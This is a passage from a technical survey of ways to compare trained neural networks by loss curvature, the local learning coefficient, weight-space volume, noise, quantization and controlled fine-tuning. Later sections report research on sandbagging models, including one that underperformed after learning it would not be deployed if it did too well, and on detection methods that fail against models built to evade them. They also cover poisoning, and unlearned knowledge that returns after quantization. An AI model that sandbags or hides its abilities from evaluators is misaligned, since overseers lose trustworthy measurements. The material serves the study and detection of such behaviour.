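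The table gives the share of the full training run over which the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The highest possible value is 10%, because each test lasted for 10% of the run.

| Starting point | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% |

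The approximation was poor in the first half of training and very good near the end. This supports using curvature to compare finished models, at least for modest further training on similar text. It doesn't show that the approximation works for fine-tuning on different data, which may move the weights farther or in other directions. Meterez and colleagues also left out the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature, and they tested only one model size and one optimizer.

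The runs in the table lowered the learning rate gradually toward the end, as is common. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights instead, the approximation matched the real loss very poorly. They also found that curvature grew as the learning rate fell. This fits a result from Watts and colleagues, who varied how much of the training run they spent lowering the learning rate. Lowering it over 20% of the run gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting after fine-tuning on code.

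## How large is the region of nearby weights that work equally well?

Neural networks usually have curves or surfaces of weights with exactly the same loss, like the curve through A and B in the two-weight example. Second derivatives give little information about how far these extend.

Along such a curve the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so the product of its eigenvalues is 0. At an isolated minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest value is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of this product, where d is the number of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that this formula no longer holds when the product is 0. Researchers therefore measure either how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls or how large it is at one chosen tolerance.

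### How fast the volume shrinks

For two weights a and b between −1 and 1, the losses a² + b² and a²b² both have their minimum, 0, at the origin. The weights with a² + b² below ε fill a disc of area πε. Because a²b² is 0 whenever either weight is 0, the weights with a²b² below ε fill a cross around both axes, with area 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

| Tolerance ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
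| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross shrinks by a factor of only six or seven.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes this rate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the exponent of ε in the formula that the volume approaches as ε goes to 0, c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1), where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) also works through, has λ = ½ and m = 2. A lower coefficient means more nearby weights do almost equally well. If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights.

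Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of the weights leave λ unchanged. This answers the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues, but it also means that λ is ½ for both A and B and can't be used to distinguish them.

Interest in the coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, according to how well each fits n training examples. If two regions fit equally well, the ratio of their probabilities grows roughly as n raised to the difference in their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the region with the lower coefficient gets about 10,000 times as much probability. The learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient.

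### Estimating the coefficient with a random walk

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for small or special models. For other networks, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the trained weights)

The walk uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient for a small batch of data, pulls them back toward their trained values with strength γ, and adds random noise. The weights move less in directions where the loss rises more steeply. These effects cancel, so every direction with ordinary curvature raises the average loss by the same amount, (ln n)/(2n), and adds ½ to the estimate, while a flat direction adds nothing.

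With a million training examples, n/ln n is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives a coefficient of 724. Errors are multiplied by the same factor, so if the loss at the trained weights is wrong by 0.001, the estimate changes by 72. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies such errors on the loss functions u² and u²v², with an unknown constant added to the loss and random noise in every evaluation.

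Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep (many-layered) linear networks, because theory gives their true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. Each walk took 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and the researchers used only the last 10% so that the loss had time to level off.

Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings. In most runs the training loss reached zero, so it could not distinguish the networks. But higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so they compared only relative values and kept the walk settings the same throughout.

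The walk can go wrong in several ways:

- If the steps are too small or too few, the weights don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. The loss has to stop rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.
- If the steps are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or the walk diverges.
- If the walk finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.
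- A stronger pull toward the start can prevent this, but if γ is too large, it drowns out the gradient and the walk no longer reflects the shape of the loss.

The right settings for estimating this region's size vary between networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for one small network, made with settings that did not transfer well to it. The estimate was 147 ± 2 for a single block of the same network and negative for one inactive unit.

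There is also no proof that the walk samples the region correctly. The existing guarantees apply only when the gradient grows slowly enough, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers don't meet this condition. Of the five samplers they tested on such networks, the best was a form of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. Plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong values without any warning.

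### The volume of weights that behave alike

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume of the region of nearby weights whose output probabilities stay within a fixed tolerance of the original network's. This tolerance is based on behavior instead of loss. In most of the experiments, the average KL divergence on a set of test inputs had to stay below 0.01.

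Every network is at a minimum of this measure, because its divergence from itself is 0. The measure therefore suits networks that are not at a minimum of the loss, such as a model partway through training or one tested on unfamiliar text. It also requires no correct answers for the test inputs.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction in weight space and find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. They repeat this for many directions, average r^d, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1. The estimate includes only weights connected to the original by a straight line that stays inside the region.

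The exponent d makes this average very hard to estimate. In a network with a million weights, a direction that extends 1% farther contributes about 10^4,321 times as much, so the longest distance in the sample determines almost the entire result. Random directions nearly always include some steep component, so they miss the directions that extend farthest. In practice, the estimate is therefore a lower bound. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m.

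Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound by favoring flatter directions and correcting the formula to account for this. They identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. On a network with 4,810 weights, this gave much larger estimates, which are more accurate because they are still lower bounds. Using the full Hessian gave almost no improvement, which surprised the researchers.

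Some weights have no effect on the test inputs, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image, so the region can have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring the region with the probability distribution used to draw the initial weights for training. The volume is then the probability that a random draw lands in the region. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability to be one in 10^360,000,000.

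The scale of the weights can affect these volumes. If a ReLU unit has 100 incoming weights and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the unweighted volume by 2^90, or about 10^27. This factor is tiny compared with the common differences of thousands of orders of magnitude between volumes, but a large network has many units to rescale. Weighting the volume by the initial distribution makes it depend on scale in another way, since very large weights are unlikely starting values.

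Behavioral volume also seems to reveal less about flat directions than λ does. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the divergence limit for Pythia-31M, the volume changed at about the rate expected if every direction were curved. They suggest this happened either because they used KL divergence or because the weighting cuts off flat directions.

### Networks that fit the same data

Researchers can use poisoning to create pairs of networks that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fit the training data but did worse on new images.

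The poisoned network had the smaller behavioral volume on both new images and the clean training images. The researchers describe the two networks' behavior on the clean training images as indistinguishable, so measuring in weight space revealed a difference that did not show in the outputs for those images. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, but its volume fell below the normal network's at around step 30,000, when their losses on new images also separated.

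In this case, an ordinary test on new images would have found the problem too. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume can eventually reveal backdoors, but these experiments do not test that.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, made similar comparisons on subsets of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on correctly labeled images and others on the same images plus mislabeled ones. They then measured how far they could move each network's weights in 500 random directions before the loss on the correctly labeled images reached 0.1. Adding mislabeled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the region noticeably smaller, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with few mislabeled images.

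However, more correctly labeled data shrinks the region too. Fan and colleagues trained one set of networks on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, then measured the regions for both sets using only the loss on the 60 digits. The networks trained on 60 digits had larger regions but were only 67.5% accurate on new digits, compared with 97.7% for the others. The less accurate networks also had larger regions on CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks trained on 0.1% of the data reached 23.0% accuracy and those trained on all of it reached 75.5%.

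A smaller region can therefore mean that a network has learned something harmful or useful. Training on mislabeled images shrank the region more than training on the same number of correctly labeled ones, but a tester who sees only the two volumes cannot tell which kind of extra training took place. Among networks trained on the same data, sharpness-aware minimization and smaller batches both gave larger regions and better accuracy, which is the usual pattern.

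### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples but becomes accurate on new ones only long after its training loss is low. Fan and colleagues followed small networks through grokking on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that the low-loss region shrank steadily. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that the local learning coefficient fell, which seems to imply that the region grew.

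In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that each square their input were trained to add numbers modulo 53. Across 100 random seeds, the average coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, although the estimates used only training data. The Hessian trace rose and fell with the coefficient until the end of this transition, then increased while the coefficient continued to fall. The estimates depend on the choice of γ.

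The two results are compatible because a lower coefficient does not guarantee a larger volume at a given tolerance. Consider the losses a² + b² and 10,000a², again with both weights between −1 and 1. The second loss does not depend on b and has the lower coefficient, ½ instead of 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, its region has an area of 0.004, compared with 0.031 for the first loss's disc. At a tolerance of 0.000001, its region is larger than the disc, with an area of 0.00004 compared with 0.0000031. A network that gains flat directions while becoming steeper in the others could therefore have a falling coefficient, a rising trace and a shrinking region at a fixed tolerance.

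Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, under technical assumptions. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the coefficient is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorizing solution, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution that has learned useful features. They confirmed that estimates for networks at the end of training grow in proportion to K and linearly with p.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give 2,783 to 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for feature learning. The solution that generalizes has the higher value, so the formulas alone do not explain why the coefficient falls during grokking. The comparison is uneven, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as fixed, while the feature-learning formula counts both layers. The feature-learning formula also assumes that all 1,024 units do distinct work. If only 343 did, its value would be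 just below 27,136, the top of the memorizing range. The evidence that grokking lowers the coefficient therefore comes from the estimates made during training.

### Steering training between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control which of two equally good solutions a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores near 1, while one that only counts brackets scores near 0.

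Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favor the solution with the lower coefficient when the losses are equal. Wang and Murfet used random walks around 30 trained models to estimate how giving each training string more weight would change each solution's coefficient. The strings that most raised the coefficient for nesting were "almost nested", meaning correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. The strings chosen to raise it for counting were "almost equal", with one extra pair of identical brackets. Both algorithms reject all of these strings, so adding more of them doesn't directly show which rule is right.

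For each version of the training data, they trained 100 new models and tested them on the omitted strings.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. Measurements on 15 of the original models showed that the added strings raised the coefficient for nesting and barely changed it for counting, which agrees with the theory.

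The other change worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet intended. They meant the "almost equal" strings to raise the coefficient for counting, but the strings lowered it for both algorithms. It fell more for nesting, so nesting still gained a relative advantage. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for a change this large.

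This is good evidence that the coefficients can help predict which algorithm training will find. It does not show that volume is the cause, because extra strings may also change how quickly gradient descent learns each rule.

### Does gradient descent favor large regions?

A tester can compare the volumes around two trained networks without knowing how training found them. Predicting which solution a new training run will find is harder, because singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. Levine calls the connection between the two a central open question, and Wang and Murfet describe it as a hypothesis with some support. The coefficient is also undefined at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, although training can spend long periods near them.

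The related volume hypothesis holds that trained networks generalize well mainly because good solutions take up much more of weight space than bad ones. If so, a "guess and check" procedure that draws random weights until they fit the training data should generalize about as well as gradient descent.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check generalizes worse than gradient descent in at least one setting. Guess and check generalizes worse as networks become wider, but better as they become deeper.

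The amount of training data also matters. In some earlier experiments, randomly sampled networks generalized poorly, while in others, volume estimates supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these conflicting experiments used training sets of different sizes. They studied sizes in between on networks with binary weights and found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

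Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples weights exactly as a Bayesian learner would, is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent settles much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so it does not spread evenly within a region. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up somewhere in a region depends on the region's volume.

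Fan and colleagues found support for this weaker version in their image experiments, where the network trained on a given dataset always had a larger region than networks trained on more data. On modular arithmetic and on separating two spirals of points, it sometimes had a smaller region, but the differences on these tasks were no larger than those between random seeds. There may also be many small regions that together take up more space than a single large one, and measuring the region around one network cannot show how many others exist.

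## What do noise, pruning and quantization bring out?

A perturbation sweep disturbs a network by increasing amounts and measures its behavior at each level. The disturbance can be adding random noise to the weights or hidden activity, deleting a share of the weights or attention heads, or reducing the number of bits used to store each weight. Two networks that behave alike when undisturbed may behave differently as the disturbance grows.

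### Comparing two curves

We can summarize a sweep by the dose at which performance falls by a set amount. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of values a weight can take until the loss has risen by 0.5. We can also use the area under the curve, or average performance over all doses.

The threshold and the area can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network's accuracy at four increasing doses is 90%, 88%, 40% and 20%, and another's is 90%, 75%, 60% and 45%. If the limit is a 10-point drop, the first network tolerates a higher dose. But its average accuracy is 59.5%, compared with 67.5% for the second. The threshold is more useful to someone who plans to compress only slightly, since the area includes doses nobody would use.

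### The choice of scale

In the two-weight example, weight noise of a fixed size disturbed B's output about seven times as much as A's, while proportional noise disturbed both equally. Noise in the hidden activity disturbs A more, because B's output weight is only 0.1. Noise of 0.1 there changes A's output by 0.1 and B's by 0.01. How robust B looks compared with A therefore depends on the kind of noise.

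Quantization has a similar problem. A common rule sets the rounding step from the largest weight, so at 4 bits the step is a seventh or an eighth of that weight, depending on the convention. For a matrix with rows (7, −5) and (0.35, −0.25), dividing the largest weight by seven gives a single step of 1, which rounds the second row to zeros. If each row has its own step, the second row's is 0.05, and rounding leaves both its weights unchanged. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) leaves out the single-step version because it did much worse at 4 bits than finer-grained ones.

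The table lists which sweeps can give a different curve after a change to the weights that leaves the function the same.

| Sweep | Rescaling a whole layer | Rescaling single units | Rotating hidden coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise of fixed size | can differ | can differ | same |
| Noise proportional to each weight | same | same | can differ |
| Rounding, one fixed step everywhere | can differ | can differ | can differ |
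| Rounding, one step per matrix | same | can differ | can differ |
| Rounding, one step per row | same | can differ | can differ |
| Deleting the smallest weights in the network | can differ | can differ | can differ |
| Deleting random attention heads | same | same | same |

Fixed-size Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so rotation does not change its typical effect. When quantization uses a separate step size for each row, rescaling a unit does not change how its incoming weights round, because the step size scales with them. But the unit's outgoing weights are spread over many rows that also hold other units' weights, so they may round differently.

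A tester can check for this problem by rescaling the weights in a copy of one network and repeating the sweep. If rescaling moves the curve by as much as the gap between the two networks' curves, that gap may reflect only the scale of the weights.

Some measures of sensitivity don't change when a network's layers are rescaled. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) proves that rescaling-invariant versions of sharpness set an upper limit on how strongly a network's output can respond to small changes in its internal activity. The proof assumes squared loss and that the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

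### Compressibility as a measure of complexity

Urdshals and colleagues measure a network's complexity by how much it can be compressed and still perform its task. The less of its capacity a network uses for the task, the more compressible it should be. This measure follows the minimum description length principle, which counts a model as simpler if it takes fewer bits to write down.

The link to the local learning coefficient, λ, comes from comparing volumes. Suppose we round each of a network's d weights to a grid with spacing h. The grid cell around the network has volume about h^d, and the region where the loss stays within a tolerance ε has volume roughly ε^λ. For the cell to be no larger than the region, each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits. At a tolerance of 0.01, a network whose loss curves upward in every direction (λ = d/2) needs about 3.3 bits per weight, and one with half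 that coefficient needs about 1.7.

This argument is informal, because a cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still extend outside it. Urdshals and colleagues also prove a more formal result. Under technical assumptions, n data points and the model can be encoded together in a length that exceeds the ideal by about λ·log n.

The paper tests the relation on checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over large parts of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ, with R² of at least 0.98, though the fits left out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so anything else that does would correlate with them too. The formula predicts a straight line for bits, which are the logarithm of the number of levels, but the paper describes the observed line sometimes in terms of bits and sometimes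 in terms of levels.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- The straight-line fits were worse when the largest weight set the rounding range. In the main experiments, the researchers had searched for the range that gave the lowest loss.
- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model.
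- Models with higher λ mostly tolerated less proportional noise. Noise of fixed size gave no such simple pattern, probably because the size of the weights changes during training.
- After deleting random attention heads and retraining for 1,000 steps, the loss curves were too jagged to compare with λ.

The relation cannot hold for every pair of networks, because A and B have the same λ but rounding to a fixed grid breaks only B. Checkpoints from one training run are a much easier case, because their weights are on similar scales.

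### Do longer-trained models lose more when quantized?

A language model usually improves as it trains on more text, but it may also become harder to compress. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models and measured how much loss quantization added. For the quantization experiments, the models had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The researchers fitted this formula:

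added loss = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantization. The fitted exponents a and b were similar, so the added loss depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as bits are removed. The formula fitted the measurements well, with an R² of 0.97.

The formula implies that more training can eventually make the quantized model worse, even while the full-precision model keeps improving. This happened in some of the smallest models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them does more harm.

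*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar trend in Pythia models. In its fit, the loss added by quantization grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53, so ten times as much training text makes the added loss about 3.4 times larger. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that random weight noise of a fixed size also does more harm as pre-training continues, so the effect is not limited to rounding.

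But the amount of text may not be the main cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured quantization error at hundreds of checkpoints from public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error rose early and then stayed fairly constant over roughly 10 trillion tokens. It increased sharply only when the developers began lowering the learning rate.

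The researchers then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The final quantization errors were similar despite the tenfold difference in text. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, but kept the learning rate constant for most of training. For 70-million-parameter models, the error grew more slowly with the amount of text than under the original schedule, and for 160-million-parameter models it stayed stable.

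This is good evidence that Kumar and colleagues' formula partly describes their training schedule. It doesn't rule out an effect of data, since the error still rose slightly while the learning rate was constant. The finding also fits the earlier result that curvature grows as the learning rate falls.

Two learning rates could look equally good before quantization but lead to different errors after it, which is the most relevant result for comparing models. Averaging weights can also make a model more robust. The released version of SmolLM3, a weighted average of two checkpoints, degraded less under 3-bit quantization than either of them.

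### Removed knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding the model's weights can bring much of this knowledge back. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

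The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to prefer that text less. Each method also used either further training on other text or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
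|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

The retrained model, an important control, scored about the same as two of the unlearned models in full precision, but it did not gain any of the text at 4 bits. The sweep therefore revealed a difference that the full-precision test had missed. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without any protection for other knowledge also stayed at zero after rounding, but only because the training had ruined it.

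Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to small weight changes. Unlearning often uses a low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities, so the weights change very little. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the 4-bit step is 25, and a change from 5 to 9 disappears because both numbers round to 0. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the change remains. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. If a typical change is 1% of a step, about 99% of the weights round to the same values as in the original.

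In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause. They argue that the removed text stays forgotten only while the weights are in a narrow region, and that rounding moves them out of it. Their plot of one model's loss along two random directions in weight space supports this, because the loss curves much more sharply for the removed text than for the retained text. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would help separate the two explanations, because the noise does not pull the weights toward the original model's rounded values.

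Wang and colleagues also report that, on news articles, retention rose from about 13% to 54% at 4 bits. The 54% is lower than the 83% above, but it uses the full-precision original model as its baseline. Across the four methods in Zhang and colleagues' news results that protect other knowledge, the average score for reproducing text rose from 7.8 to 31.5, or from 13% to 54% of the original model's full-precision score of 58.4. Rounding also lowers the original model's score, to 34.2, and 31.5 is 92% of that. A sweep should compare models at the same dose, because general damage from compression can otherwise hide how much they have in common.

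Larger weight changes can make unlearning survive rounding, but they can also damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with a penalty, this lowered the 4-bit score on the books from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score for related knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5.

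In these cases the knowledge returned by accident, but someone can deliberately build a model that looks harmless until a user compresses it. Safety tests on a full-precision model therefore do not cover its compressed versions.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does badly on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to detect this by adding noise to the weights. They reasoned that noise should almost never greatly improve a model that isn't sandbagging, but that it may disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the hidden ability.

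The researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. For each model, they divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. Some models were instructed to answer wrongly. Others were "password-locked", or trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but it was also given a note that developers would not deploy it if it did too well.

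| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, hazardous knowledge | instructions | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | instructions | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school math | password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, school math | note about deployment | 1.075 | 1.515 |

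A simple classifier using only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training. Accuracy on 30 math problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy versions of Mistral Large, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

The largest ratios are harder to interpret. A ratio of 10.286 could mean a real recovery, from 7% to 72%, or a rise from 2.4% to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model told to answer wrongly can therefore improve because noise makes its answers random. Guessing does not explain the math results, where the model has to produce a number.

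The method did much worse on models built to be hard to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested it on two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of which had learned to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spreads around the averages, which were 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations of roughly normal distributions, a cutoff halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

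Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of around 2 in models that were only told to sandbag, so the earlier success may depend on how the underperformance arises. They judged the method unreliable, and it also takes many runs. Adding noise to hidden activity has not worked well for a related task either. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added noise to one layer of models trained to keep a secret, after searching for the best layer and noise level for each model. The noisy replies did not significantly help auditors discover the secrets.

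Later work also casts doubt on the assumption that noise rarely improves an honest model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This noise level is well within the range Tice and colleagues used. Many noisy versions did better than the original on a given task, and the share grew with model size. The versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others. Some of the gains came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

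Picking the best of many noisy models also exaggerates the improvement. A full sweep by Tice and colleagues tests about 500 noisy versions, so the best score will often beat the original partly by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 noisy versions of each of 18 models at several noise levels, kept each model's 20 best on one set of math problems, and tested those on new problems. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected versions did.

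Even a real improvement under weight noise may reveal little about the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and created variants by adding a fixed random number to the score of each possible output token. Choosing the best variants and letting them vote also substantially improved performance on specialized tasks. Similar gains from weight noise could therefore come from a small shift in which tokens the model is likely to output, though this result does not rule out useful structure in the nearby weights.

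## What does controlled fine-tuning reveal?

Unlike noise, pruning and rounding, fine-tuning changes a network's weights toward a chosen behavior, so it can show which of two networks is closer to that behavior. Suppose two models refuse the same harmful requests, but one starts complying after ten training steps and the other after a hundred. If the training is the same for both, the difference must come from their starting weights.

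In controlled fine-tuning, testers train both networks on the same data with the same settings, including the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of steps and order of the examples. They should repeat each run with several random seeds, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning experiments also need two kinds of control. The first is a control model, which resembles the target model but lacks the suspected behavior. Fine-tuning it on that behavior shows how quickly an ordinary model learns it. The second is a control dataset for an unrelated behavior, such as answering in Greek. Fine-tuning the target model on this dataset shows how quickly it learns new things in general.

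One control model may not be enough, because the seed of the original training also matters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports evidence that language models of the same size can either solve a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on their initial seed. Null pairs, which are networks trained the same way from different seeds, show how large a difference the seed alone can produce.

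### Reading the learning curves

Every few training steps, the tester measures either the loss or how strongly the behavior appears, and plots it for both networks. The usual summaries are the number of steps each network needs to reach a threshold, the area between the two curves, and their gap at the end of training.

The two-weight networks show how much these measures can disagree. Both networks output 1 at x = 1, and the new target is 2. If we train only the output weight b with a learning rate of 0.01, A's error shrinks by 1% at each step, while B's falls to zero in one. To get within 0.1 of the target, A takes 230 steps and B takes one. The errors over all steps add up to 100 for A and 1 for B, so the area between the error curves is 99. The gap between their outputs is 0.99 after one step, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.0001 after 1,000.

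The final gap can miss a large difference when both networks have time to finish learning. Counting the steps to reach a threshold avoids this, but the count depends on the threshold chosen, and a network that never reaches it has no count. The area uses the whole curve, but a long, slow tail can account for most of it.

### Why equal outputs can part after one step

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, derive exactly how far two networks with equal outputs move apart when further training changes only their output layers. A gradient step on example i changes the output weights in proportion to the hidden activity that example i produces. The output for another example j therefore changes by

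learning rate × error signal for i × (hidden activity for i · hidden activity for j)

The error signal is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Networks with equal outputs have equal error signals, so only the dot product on the right can differ between them. The Gram matrix is the table of these dot products for all pairs of inputs.

Now suppose we train each network on one example at a time, returning to the original weights before each new example, and compare the predictions on all inputs after each step. The proposition is:

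Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ − Qᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_P − K_Q‖²

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two networks' predictions after a step on example i, η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and K_P and K_Q are the Gram matrices. The predictions stay equal after each of these steps only if the Gram matrices are identical.

At x = 1, the hidden activities of A and B are 1 and 10, so their Gram matrices have single entries of 1 and 100. After one step, A's output weight and output are both 1.01. B's output weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so its output is 2.0. The gap between the outputs is 0.99, which matches the formula: 0.01 × (100 − 1).

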